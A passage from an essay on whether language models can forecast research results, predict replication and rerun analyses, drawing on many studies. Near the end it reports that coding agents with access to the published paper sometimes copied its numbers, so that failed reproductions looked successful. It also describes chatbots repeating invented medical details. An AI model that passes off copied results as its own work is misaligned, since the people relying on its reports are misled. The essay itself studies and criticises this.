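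If forecast errors followed a bell curve, a gap of at least 5.3 standard errors would occur about once in 8 million studies. The result may still be true, because the forecast may be wrong. A model trained only on reports of starvation diets for diabetes would have assigned a similarly low probability to insulin's actual effect. Also, when most papers are sound, even a good check produces many false alarms, as Carlisle's baseline test does.

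An unsurprising result isn't necessarily true either, because someone who invents a trial could ask the same model what effect to expect and then report that effect.

When the gap is small, the forecast is more useful for correcting the reported result. If the trial had reported 0.20, the gap would be only 1.4 combined standard errors. Averaging the forecast and the reported result, with each weighted by the inverse of its squared standard error, would give an estimate of about 0.11.

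### Choosing between two abstracts

All of this depends on whether models can forecast results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test, BrainBench, in which models choose which of two versions of an abstract is the original instead of predicting a number. The test uses 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal, each paired with an altered version that has the same background and methods but a different result, for example with "increases" changed to "decreases" throughout.

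The researchers did not ask the models which abstract was real. They calculated how predictable each version was, using a measure called perplexity. If a model gives the successive words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₜ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(−1/t)

If a model assigns four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the product of the probabilities is 0.02 and the perplexity is 2.7. If a changed word lowers the third probability to 0.05, the perplexity rises to 3.8. Luo and colleagues counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

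The 15 models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The fifth of neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on an abstract were right 66.2% of the time. The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the result, so they were also using the background and methods. They were more likely to be right when the gap in perplexity was larger.

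Still, the test counted the published result as correct, whether or not it was true. A model can do well by learning what neuroscience papers usually report, but it would then tend to reject a discovery that broke the pattern. Choosing between two versions also doesn't test whether a model can predict how large an effect should be.

### Simulated survey experiments

Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether language models can forecast the size of an effect. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer after reading each version of an experiment's material. They used the difference between the simulated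 groups' answers as the forecast, rather than asking the model for the effect directly.

The forecasts correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on a very similar set of effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. In 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

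The forecasts were also around twice as large as the real effects, according to a commentary by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. A correlation can't show this error, because doubling every forecast doesn't change the correlation.

A model that overestimates effects can make exaggerated findings look plausible. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 and a small study exaggerates it to 0.20. A model that doubles effects would also forecast 0.20, so the study's result would look right. An analyst who knows about the bias can halve the forecasts first, but the right correction may differ for another model or kind of experiment.

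Other early results varied widely. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts for one large study of emotions and gender correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics, though experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were harder to predict. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a model asked to estimate effects directly gave values that averaged 13.2 times those found in the experiments, but the experiments were themselves simulations.

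### Forecasts from study plans

The best evidence on current models comes from economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models without web access to forecast studies' results from the plans researchers had registered beforehand, then compared the forecasts with the actual results, which came out after each model's training data ended. The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers, almost all reporting randomised experiments, on subjects from school phone bans to job-search advice.

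The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could be tested fairly only on the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026. The benchmark in the table predicts each paper's effects from the average effect in the other papers.

| Forecast | Median error (standard deviations) | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

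Always forecasting zero gave a mean squared error of 0.040. Every figure includes chance error in the studies, which no forecaster could predict. Where Vivalt could subtract this chance error, the mean squared error was 0.015 for Astra and 0.032 for the benchmark, so the model removed more than half of the avoidable error.

The intervals were also fairly reliable. For five of the six models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of results fell inside the 80% intervals. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, only 65.3% did. Errors tended to be larger when the intervals were wider, so interval width helped identify which results were hard to predict. Vivalt asked for intervals that included the study's chance error, so an analyst using them to measure how surprising a result was would not add the standard error again.

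These figures also show why the "once in 8 million" above is unreliable. If Astra's errors followed a single bell curve with a median size of 0.053, their mean squared error would be about 0.006. The actual value is more than three times that, because a few papers had results far from the forecasts. Astra may have given wide intervals for some of those papers, but a checker should not rely on the bell curve for extreme cases. It is safer to check how often the model's past forecasts missed by as many standard errors as the one in question.

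The sample probably makes the models look more accurate than they are. Vivalt began with 14,103 possible questions, and most had no matching result in the papers. Researchers who write a detailed plan may also run more predictable studies, and forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. Vivalt compared the models with simple benchmarks, not with people answering the same questions, so the study can't show that the models predict results better than economists do.

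### Results outside social science

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested forecasts of experiments that anyone can run in minutes. AI models proposed 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. For half of the changes, the researchers asked for something reasonable that would make the program worse. Five models then read the code and each proposed change, and predicted the new score. The researchers measured all score changes, predicted and actual, in standard deviations of the actual score changes on the same task.

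| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) | Slope of predicted on actual change | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Even the best model made serious mistakes. Opus 5.5 predicted that one change to the dog-breed program would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the change raised it by 1.00.

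Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that all five models underestimate the size of changes. For example, when the actual improvement was 2, Opus 5.5 forecast only about 1.2 on average. But even an ideal forecaster's predictions would fall short of the largest actual changes, because those are partly luck, which nobody can forecast. If a forecaster's numbers are right on average, the slope equals R², and every model in the table has a slope higher than its R².

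Someone using a forecast needs to know the reverse, how large the actual change is likely to be given the predicted one. Dividing R² by the slope gives the answer. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1, the actual change averaged about 0.8, and for the other models it was between 0.6 and 0.7. By this measure the models overstated the changes, though by less than GPT-4 did in social science.

Scores for forecasting results in the natural sciences have been much lower. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models from around the start of 2026 answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. Many questions required a specific number or a written explanation, so these scores are not comparable with BrainBench's 81%.

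The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the outcome. Vivalt's newer models gave informative intervals, but for a different subject and a different kind of question. An analyst should therefore check a model's intervals in the relevant field before using them to call a result surprising.

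### When models accept false findings

A model that can predict results may still repeat a false one as true when it appears in a scholarly form. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues posted two fake preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. The papers contained obvious jokes, including thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy, but several chatbots later described the condition to users as real.

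Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York measured how often language models accept false medical details in a 2025 study. They wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each with one invented detail, such as a disease or a blood test that doesn't exist. Six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt that told them to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. Those models are now old, so the rates are probably out of date, but the test is easy to repeat on newer ones.

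If a paper describes an invented disease, a model can look for other mentions of the disease and find none. The same search can't distinguish an invented result about a real disease from a genuinely new one, because neither has been mentioned elsewhere. The model then has to rely on how plausible the result is and how convincing the paper looks.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that a convincing appearance is evidence that a paper is true only as long as true papers look convincing more often than false ones. Suppose 80% of true papers look convincing and 20% of false ones do. A convincing appearance then multiplies the odds that a paper is true by four. If AI tools make 80% of false papers look convincing too, the multiplier falls to one, and a convincing appearance no longer changes the odds.

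Several researchers have studied how AI systems can produce that appearance. *PseudoBench* (2026) has AI research agents write papers supporting pseudoscientific claims. An AI judge scores each paper on how closely it resembles a real one and, separately, on how persuasive it is, which includes its use of invented data, borrowed authority and unnecessary formulas. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues loaded custom versions of ChatGPT with papers from viXra, a site that posts papers with little or no screening, and prepared questions for them. Users of such a system see a fluent answer but not the quality of the papers behind it.

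Asking a model for a forecast before showing it the result offers some protection, because a polished results section can't influence the forecast. This doesn't help if the false claim is already in the training data, or if the researchers described the design dishonestly.

### Designing the prompt

The main choice is whether to ask the model for a judgment before or after it sees the result. People who already know a result judge a study's methods differently, and indirect evidence suggests that models have trouble weighing results too. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models biological hypotheses, for example that a certain drug lowers a certain gene's activity in one type of cancer cell. They then revealed up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each one asked again for the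 probability that the hypothesis was true.

More evidence moved every model towards the right answer, but the models generally changed their probabilities too much. For example, a model might multiply the odds of a hypothesis by ten after seeing a result, when the outcomes justified multiplying them by only three. The order of the results also affected the probabilities, although the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order. Two leading models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores were no better than always answering 0.5 would give.

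These were results from related experiments, so the study doesn't directly compare a model's forecasts before and after it sees the result it is predicting. The study is still a good reason to get the model's forecast before showing it the result, and then calculate the surprise by formula instead of asking the model how surprised it is.

Another option is to tell the model how experts reason. Vivalt tried one prompt that asked for a reference class from the relevant literature and another that asked for several scenarios. Neither consistently improved the forecasts. Igoe and colleagues told models to start from a prior of 0.5, which was the true base rate. Calibration improved modestly, but the models became worse at ranking the hypotheses.

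Specific facts seem to help models more than advice does. In the study by Sehwag and colleagues, background knowledge chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while background that the models wrote themselves often lowered it. Opus 5.5 also predicted machine-learning results better when it had the exact code change and a description of the data. A list of effects from similar studies may therefore help a model more than a general checklist, although none of these experiments tested a full checklist of the cues that human forecasters use.

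Averaging several runs of the same prompt is cheap but adds little, because the runs share nearly all of their errors. When Vivalt repeated the forecasts, Astra's answers changed by 0.011 standard deviations on average. If two forecasts differ by that much, their variance is 0.0055², or 0.00003, and averaging them lowers the mean squared error of 0.021 by only that amount.

Combining different forecasters is more promising. Bickley reports that in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, model and human forecasts together were more accurate than either alone. This may be because models and people find different items hard. In BrainBench, the difficulty of abstracts for models correlated only weakly with their difficulty for people (0.15), while the correlation between different models was much higher (0.75). Adding a second model would therefore probably help less than adding a person.

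More reasoning before the answer sometimes improves predictions. Opus 5.5's R² on the machine-learning changes rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.49 at the highest, but the two weakest models hardly improved. In Vivalt's study, lowering the reasoning effort increased the mean squared error of some forecasts by up to 9% and slightly reduced it for others.

For a plausibility check, the analyst should first remove the result from everything the model will read, including the title, which often reveals it. The prompt should state that treatments can help, harm or do nothing, as Bansal and colleagues' prompt did for changes to code. It should also specify whether the interval is for the true effect or the reported estimate. After recording the forecast, the analyst can show the model the result and ask what might explain the gap.

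## Training a model to predict replication

Unlike a prompt, which can draw only on what a model already knows, training changes the model itself. A developer gives the model many claims, each labeled with whether it replicated, and adjusts the model until its answers come closer to the labels. The main difficulty is finding enough claims whose replication results are known.

### Outcomes or expert opinions

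The obvious training data are the outcomes of replications, but these are scarce. Even SCORE, with hundreds of researchers, tested only 274 claims, of which 151 replicated, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). Each outcome is also a noisy measure of a claim's chance of replicating, because a claim with a 60% chance is recorded as either a 1 or a 0.

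Expert forecasts are much more plentiful than replication results, since SCORE's two forecasting teams each assessed 3,000 papers. The forecasts are also finer-grained than a yes or no. But a model that copies experts will copy their mistakes. Market prices for the 103 claims that Gordon and colleagues pooled were about 0.14 too high on average, so a model that imitated the traders perfectly would also be too optimistic.

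A model that imitates the experts imperfectly also loses some of their accuracy. Market prices for those claims had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes. If a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the prices and contain no other information about replication, their correlation with the outcomes will be only 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29.

One compromise is to train a model on expert forecasts first and then use replication outcomes to correct its predictions. The correction requires estimating two numbers, one to remove the average optimism and one to make the predictions more or less extreme. A few hundred outcomes are enough for that, but probably too few to teach a model from scratch what makes a claim believable.

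### Early systems

The first systems were trained on replication outcomes, using methods much simpler than today's language models. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, collected 131 replications from psychology and economics, of which 56 succeeded. They recorded features of each one, such as the original sample size, effect size and p-value, the number of authors and the length of the paper.

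They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might split the findings first by whether the sample was above a certain size, then by whether the finding was an interaction, meaning an effect that depends on a second variable (for example, a treatment that works only for women). Interactions were a useful warning sign, since only eight of 41 replicated, compared with 48 of the other 90 findings.

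To validate the model, Altmejd and colleagues split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They repeated this with new splits until they had 100 results. The median AUC was 0.79 and the median accuracy was 69%, while always predicting failure would have been right 57% of the time. A model that used only the effect size and p-value did somewhat worse, but about as well as a linear model that used all the features.

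The researchers had also used these results to choose the best algorithm, which could make it look better than it was. So they registered predictions for 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before anyone had repeated them. The model was right on 15 of the 21 (71%). Always predicting success would have been right on 13. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.43 for the model and 0.30 for a prediction market. Most of the claims in the training data had failed to replicate, and where the model and the market disagreed, the model had often wrongly predicted failure.

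In 2020 Yang Yang, Youyou Wu and Brian Uzzi used the text of papers to predict whether their findings would replicate. Their method gives each word a list of numbers, chosen so that words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. Averaging these lists over a whole paper gives a numerical summary of its wording, and a classifier learns which summaries go with successful replications. They trained it on 96 studies and tested it on 317 others, where it reached AUCs of up to 0.78. Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Uzzi's business school, reported that the model was as accurate as prediction markets.

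Three years later, *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) applied a similar model to thousands of papers whose findings nobody had tried to replicate. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"* (2023) reports that the model scored 14,126 papers and gave them an average 42% chance of replicating. In the same article, Uzzi says that the numbers in papers were "basically uncorrelated with replication". This is hard to reconcile with the results of Altmejd and colleagues, whose model's most useful features were the p-value, the effect size and the statistical power calculated from them.

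In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) found that 37 of the 388 entries in the 2023 training data were duplicates. Duplicates can inflate a model's score because it may be tested on papers that were also in its training data. Their rebuilt model had an AUC of 0.68, compared with the published 0.74. After they removed the duplicates and adjusted the settings, the AUC rose to 0.76, so duplicates were probably not the main reason for the original result.

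A text model might also just learn which topics replicate. In *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues tested whether a paper's wording improves predictions when the model already has the topic, design, statistics and author details. They used 299 replications, of which 42% succeeded, and averaged their results over 10,000 random splits of the data, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

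| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Features of the paper, its authors and the replication | 0.696 |
| Wording of the study alone | 0.703 |
| Both | 0.725 |

Adding the papers' wording to the model improved its forecasts in 70% of the splits. It helped more when the researchers trained the model on papers published before 2012 and tested it on later ones. The AUC then rose from 0.673 to 0.820, though there were only about 60 later papers. Studies that replicated tended to be described in detailed, complex and confident language, while the descriptions of those that failed were vaguer and more positive. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors' wording reflects their hunches about whether their findings are true.

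### SCORE's machine systems

SCORE let researchers try more elaborate systems on a wider range of fields. Teams led from Pennsylvania State University, the University of Southern California and the company TwoSix Technologies each built one. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods, which included markets of artificial traders, models based on study features, and programs that analyse the structure of a paper's argument.

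The teams designed these systems to predict what human experts would say. The systems' forecasts matched the overall spread of expert opinion modestly well, but did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that failed. A system can match the spread without using any information about individual claims. For example, if experts give a quarter of claims a forecast of 0.8, a system can match that part of the spread by giving 0.8 to a random quarter.

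Training on expert opinion may partly explain the failure, but a related system trained on replication outcomes did little better. Chakravorti and others at Pennsylvania State trained artificial traders on 402 replications. Each trader represents one earlier study, described by 41 features such as its p-value, its authors' records and the journal that published it. Traders whose study replicated buy only "will replicate" contracts, and the rest buy only "will not replicate" contracts. A trader buys when a new claim's features are close enough to its study's and the price is low enough. During training, traders that make money survive and produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

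The test covered 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. The artificial traders' final prices all fell between $0.61 and $0.76, so they predicted that every claim would replicate. They were right about the 17 that did. In a second set of markets, researchers from relevant fields traded alongside the artificial traders, and those markets were right about 16 claims.

| Calculated from the final prices | Artificial traders only | Artificial and human traders |
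|---|---|---|
| Right | 17 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Brier score | 0.249 | 0.246 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Both Brier scores are almost the same as 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. The AUCs suggest that the prices contained a little information about which claims were stronger, even though the artificial traders never predicted a failure. Chakravorti found that the mixed markets had a smaller average gap between price and outcome in four of the six fields, but with only five claims per field, these differences are not reliable.

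There is also little evidence that mixed markets beat people trading alone. Chakravorti compared the two in three fields. In psychology, people alone did better, with an average gap of 0.378, compared with 0.523 for the mixed market. Economics was practically a tie. The mixed market did best in sociology (0.424, compared with 0.536 for people alone), but that result may come from a typing error. An AI-assisted review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, points out that one sociology claim has a human price of $0.23 but is listed as a prediction of success. If the price should have been $0.77, the gap for people alone falls to 0.428.

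### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited anyone to predict whether research claims would replicate, using any automated method, including language models (*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). Teams received hundreds of earlier replication outcomes for training. For each new claim, they were given details of the article, the text of the result and, where available, its effect size and p-value, and had to estimate the probability that the claim would replicate.

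| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams whose best model beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top- and bottom-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, every team scored better than random numbers between 0 and 1 (an expected Brier score of 0.33) but worse than always answering 0.5. About half of the claims replicated, whatever probability the models gave them.

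The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The best models did as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. All eight teams that returned from the first round improved, so stronger newcomers can't explain the change. In the second round, teams had the outcomes of the 132 first-round claims, which came from SCORE, as did the new claims. They may also have had better language models or methods.

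For the third round, the organisers used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The teams had more outcomes to train on, but only eight of the 15 beat 0.25. The models could still rank the claims by how likely they were to replicate, as 61% of the top-rated fifth replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom fifth. But the claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted.

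The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have expected a replication rate like those in the first two rounds. This would have been enough to put a cautious forecaster over the 0.25 limit, since answering 0.55 for every claim when 46% replicated would score 0.257. But an error of that size adds only about 0.008 to the score, so a model that distinguishes well between claims that replicate and claims that don't should still stay under the limit. The models may also have learned patterns specific to SCORE's claims, which would be more worrying. The drop could also be partly chance, since the third round had only 41 claims.

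Counting only each team's best model makes the results look better than they are. A team that answers 0.4 or 0.6 at random for each of the 41 claims has about a 27% chance of beating 0.25. Teams could enter three sets of answers in the first round, and the chance that at least one of three random sets succeeds is about 60%. So eight successes out of 15 is weak evidence that those eight teams' models could predict replication. This kind of luck can't explain the second round, where all 15 succeeded on 130 claims.

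The organisers' summaries of the three rounds do not describe the leading teams' methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gains came from training, better prompts or a well-chosen statistical formula. The organisers promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026. They want models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone treats automated prediction as a solution. The prediction markets for 28 classic findings scored 0.22, so they would also have missed that target.

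### Fine-tuning on known results

A developer would normally train a language model for this task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Each example might contain a description of a study, followed by "yes" if the claim replicated and "no" if it did not. The training raises the probability the model gives to the right answer. But a model with billions of adjustable numbers can memorise a few hundred answers without learning anything that applies to new claims, so the developer must keep some claims out of the training data and stop training when performance on them no longer improves.

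Researchers have had more success where results are plentiful. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs of AI research ideas to predict which idea in each pair had worked better. The model, helped by a program that searched for related papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, trained models to predict how the training of other AI models would turn out. The researchers gave each model the settings and the first 20% of a training run, and it forecast the rest. They scored it by how much it reduced the error compared with a baseline of repeating the last observed value. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no improvement and a negative score is worse than the baseline.

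They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on up to 8,727 public runs. On smooth curves, which track a model's prediction error, its score rose from 0.38 to 0.73 on one set and from 0.47 to 0.71 on another, matching the best large language models. On noisy curves, which mostly track the reward a model earns, it scored −0.03 after training on 918 runs and −0.32 after training on all 8,727. The extra data made it worse because most of the added runs were of a different kind. A later version showed some skill on noisy curves, scoring 0.22, but it was tested on a different set of runs.

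These results are a reason for caution about fine-tuning on replication outcomes, which are also noisy and are far scarcer. A simpler method may also be enough. On 129 newer runs, a collection of decision trees scored 0.76, while a smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.72.

Past results can also improve predictions without any training. When Zhao and colleagues added the complete curves of three similar runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt, its error on smooth curves fell by 39%. A prompt for predicting replication could similarly include the most similar claims that other teams have already tested, along with the outcomes. These examples would also serve as an explicit reference class, which a reader could inspect and dispute.

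### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning might teach a model how to reason about a paper, which fine-tuning on "yes" and "no" doesn't do. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability, which a program scores against the actual replication result. Training then makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose a claim failed to replicate, and the model makes four attempts at estimating the probability that it would replicate, giving 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the reward is 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (0 here), the attempts receive rewards of 0.96, 0.84, 0.64 and 0.36, an average of 0.70. Training then makes reasoning like that behind the 0.2 and 0.4 more likely, and reasoning like that behind the 0.6 and 0.8 less likely. Because this reward is 1 minus the Brier score, the model gets the highest expected reward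 by reporting its actual probability estimate. A reward for being on the right side of 0.5 would give no incentive for calibration.

A single outcome can reward the worse reasoning, as it would if the claim in the example really had a 70% chance of replicating but happened to fail. The method therefore needs outcomes for many claims, so that such errors cancel out. The model also must not already know the outcomes, or the training will reward it for remembering them.

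In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used this approach to train a fairly small model on prediction market questions about world events. The model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1, and better calibrated. But replication projects provide much less training data, having produced only hundreds of outcomes in more than a decade, while prediction markets settle thousands of questions a year.

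A developer could instead train the model on other results, such as those from machine-learning experiments, which take minutes to run, or from preregistered studies, whose results researchers report whether or not they are significant. Preregistered results would be better than ordinary published ones because a model trained on what journals publish would learn to expect exaggerated effects. It is unclear how much of the skill would carry over to predicting replication. Zhao and colleagues found that skill at forecasting smooth curves did not carry over to noisy ones, even though both kinds of curve came from training AI models.

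### Learning the field instead of the claim

A model can also predict replication fairly well without assessing any claim. Among the 103 pooled claims, 18 of the 54 from social psychology replicated, compared with 32 of the other 49. A model that gave every social psychology claim the same low forecast and every other claim the same high one would have an AUC of 0.66, equal to the median in the second round of the Challenge. Within social psychology, it would predict replication no better than chance.

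(This doesn't mean that the Challenge teams relied on the same shortcut. SCORE covered many fields, and their replication rates seem to differ less.)

A field's replication record is a reasonable starting point for a prior, but it is a mistake to treat the resulting forecast as an assessment of the particular claim. For example, an editor at a social psychology journal who used this model would get the same low forecast for every submission.

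Removing field labels from the data may not stop a model from relying on differences between fields, because other features can indicate the field. When Altmejd and colleagues removed the labels for economics, social psychology and cognitive psychology, accuracy hardly changed. The labels may not have been useful for prediction, or other features may have supplied the same information. For example, 44% of the social psychology studies tested interactions, compared with 27% in cognitive psychology.

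Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found that forecasts from their rebuilt text model were related to features of style, such as the number of nouns. They warn that such a model can learn the habits and prestige of particular journals. Herzenstein and colleagues controlled for subfield and 45 keywords. This makes it less likely that their model relied on topic alone, but the keywords can't capture all the information about topic in the text.

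Prestige can also be a direct input to the model. A presentation by Rajtmajer lists university rank among the possible inputs to the artificial markets, along with features of the journal and citations. Wu and colleagues found that their model's forecasts were unrelated to the prestige of an author's university, but higher for authors with more publications and citations. Those authors may do more reliable work, or the model may have learned to recognise how experienced authors write. If the model was responding to writing style, an unknown researcher with a sound study would get an unfairly low score.

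Such cues also stop working once authors know about them. Altmejd and colleagues note that longer papers replicated less often, so authors could raise their scores by cutting pages without improving the research. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* makes the same objection to models based on text. The objection is more serious now that anyone can ask a language model to rewrite a vague paper in a detailed, confident style.

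One way to discourage these shortcuts is to train on pairs of claims from the same field, ideally the same journal, and ask the model which one replicated. Both claims share a field, so the model can't use it to choose between them. The 54 social psychology claims would give 18 × 36 = 648 pairs in which one claim replicated and the other didn't. But those pairs still contain only 54 outcomes, so the model could memorise them almost as easily as before.

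## Using models to find errors and fabricated data

It can take years to find out whether a claim replicates, but if a model reports that a table doesn't match its underlying data, someone can check that the same day. Among the tasks in this section, rerunning an analysis is the easiest to check because the answer is a number. Confirming a mistake in a paper's reasoning usually takes an expert, and confirming fabrication usually takes the original records.

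### Rerunning the analysis

The simplest task for a model is to rerun a study's original code on its original data. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow for doing this, which was run on 92 studies using instrumental variables, a way of estimating cause and effect without an experiment. It succeeded for 87% of the studies, and for all of those with accessible data and code. The sample was favourable because people had already reproduced the estimates in 67 of the 92.

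*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, language models that can write and run programs, on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Nearly all the tasks involved results that the researchers had reproduced identically three times. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. Codex often failed for mundane reasons, such as a missing software package or a file path that worked only on the original author's computer.

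Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to say so. Both agents always said so when they had only the available data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code was right on only 63% of these tasks and Codex on 90%, because they tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Ten tasks are too few for a precise rate, but the mistake is serious because it makes a failed reproduction look like a success.

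Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, avoided this problem by hiding the results. For each of 48 papers, a model extracted a description of the methods and blanked out the numbers in the tables. The agents received both, along with the data, and had to write their own code. The three agents that did best at matching signs produced coefficients with the same sign as the published ones 85% to 91% of the time. The best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the originals more than 80% of the time.

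Kohler and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, and fewer to mistakes by the agents. An AI model did the tracing, so the split is approximate. An author could run the same test before submission to find steps missing from the paper.

Materials can be incomplete even in machine learning, where sharing code is common. The Chinese news report *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes a US company's audit of the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a leading conference. AI agents found at least five testable claims in 92 of the papers. They reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 papers, and at least 80% in eight. Some code lacked essential files, and four papers relied on models that were no longer available. One paper's main selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but its released version trained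 6.31%.

### Letting the model choose the analysis

A model has more freedom when it receives a claim and a dataset and must decide how to use the data to test the claim. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 this task for 180 SCORE studies, with five separate attempts at each. They also gave the model each study's paper and told it not to copy any results.

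The model produced no usable effect size for 11 studies. In the other 169, it reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80% of cases and came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 24%. Some of the datasets came from replications because the original data were unavailable, so a correct analysis of those may well give a different effect.

Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies, most of which had their original data.

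| Compared with the original study | Model | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 65% | 66% |

This doesn't make the model the better analyst, because the human analysts were free to use any method they could defend, while the model may have stayed closer to the authors' choices. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts'. Simple copying is unlikely to be the reason, since the model recovered almost as many effects when it was given only the abstract (22%).

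Agreement with the original conclusions is also a flawed measure, because someone who endorsed every conclusion without opening the data would score 100%. A test of whether a model can recognise bad results has to include some.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 39 SCORE replications, of which 20 had succeeded and 19 had failed. The agent received the new data and code, reran the analysis and decided whether the claim had replicated. With GPT-5, it agreed with the human team on 30 of the 39 (77%). Giving the same answer every time would have been right on at most 20. Some of the agent's mistakes came from translating code into another programming language, which made the code easier to run but sometimes changed the numbers.

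The agent was much worse at finding new data. The human team had used data from the web in 19 of the studies, and GPT-5 found all the necessary sources for only three of them. Newer models may search better.

### Flags from thousands of papers

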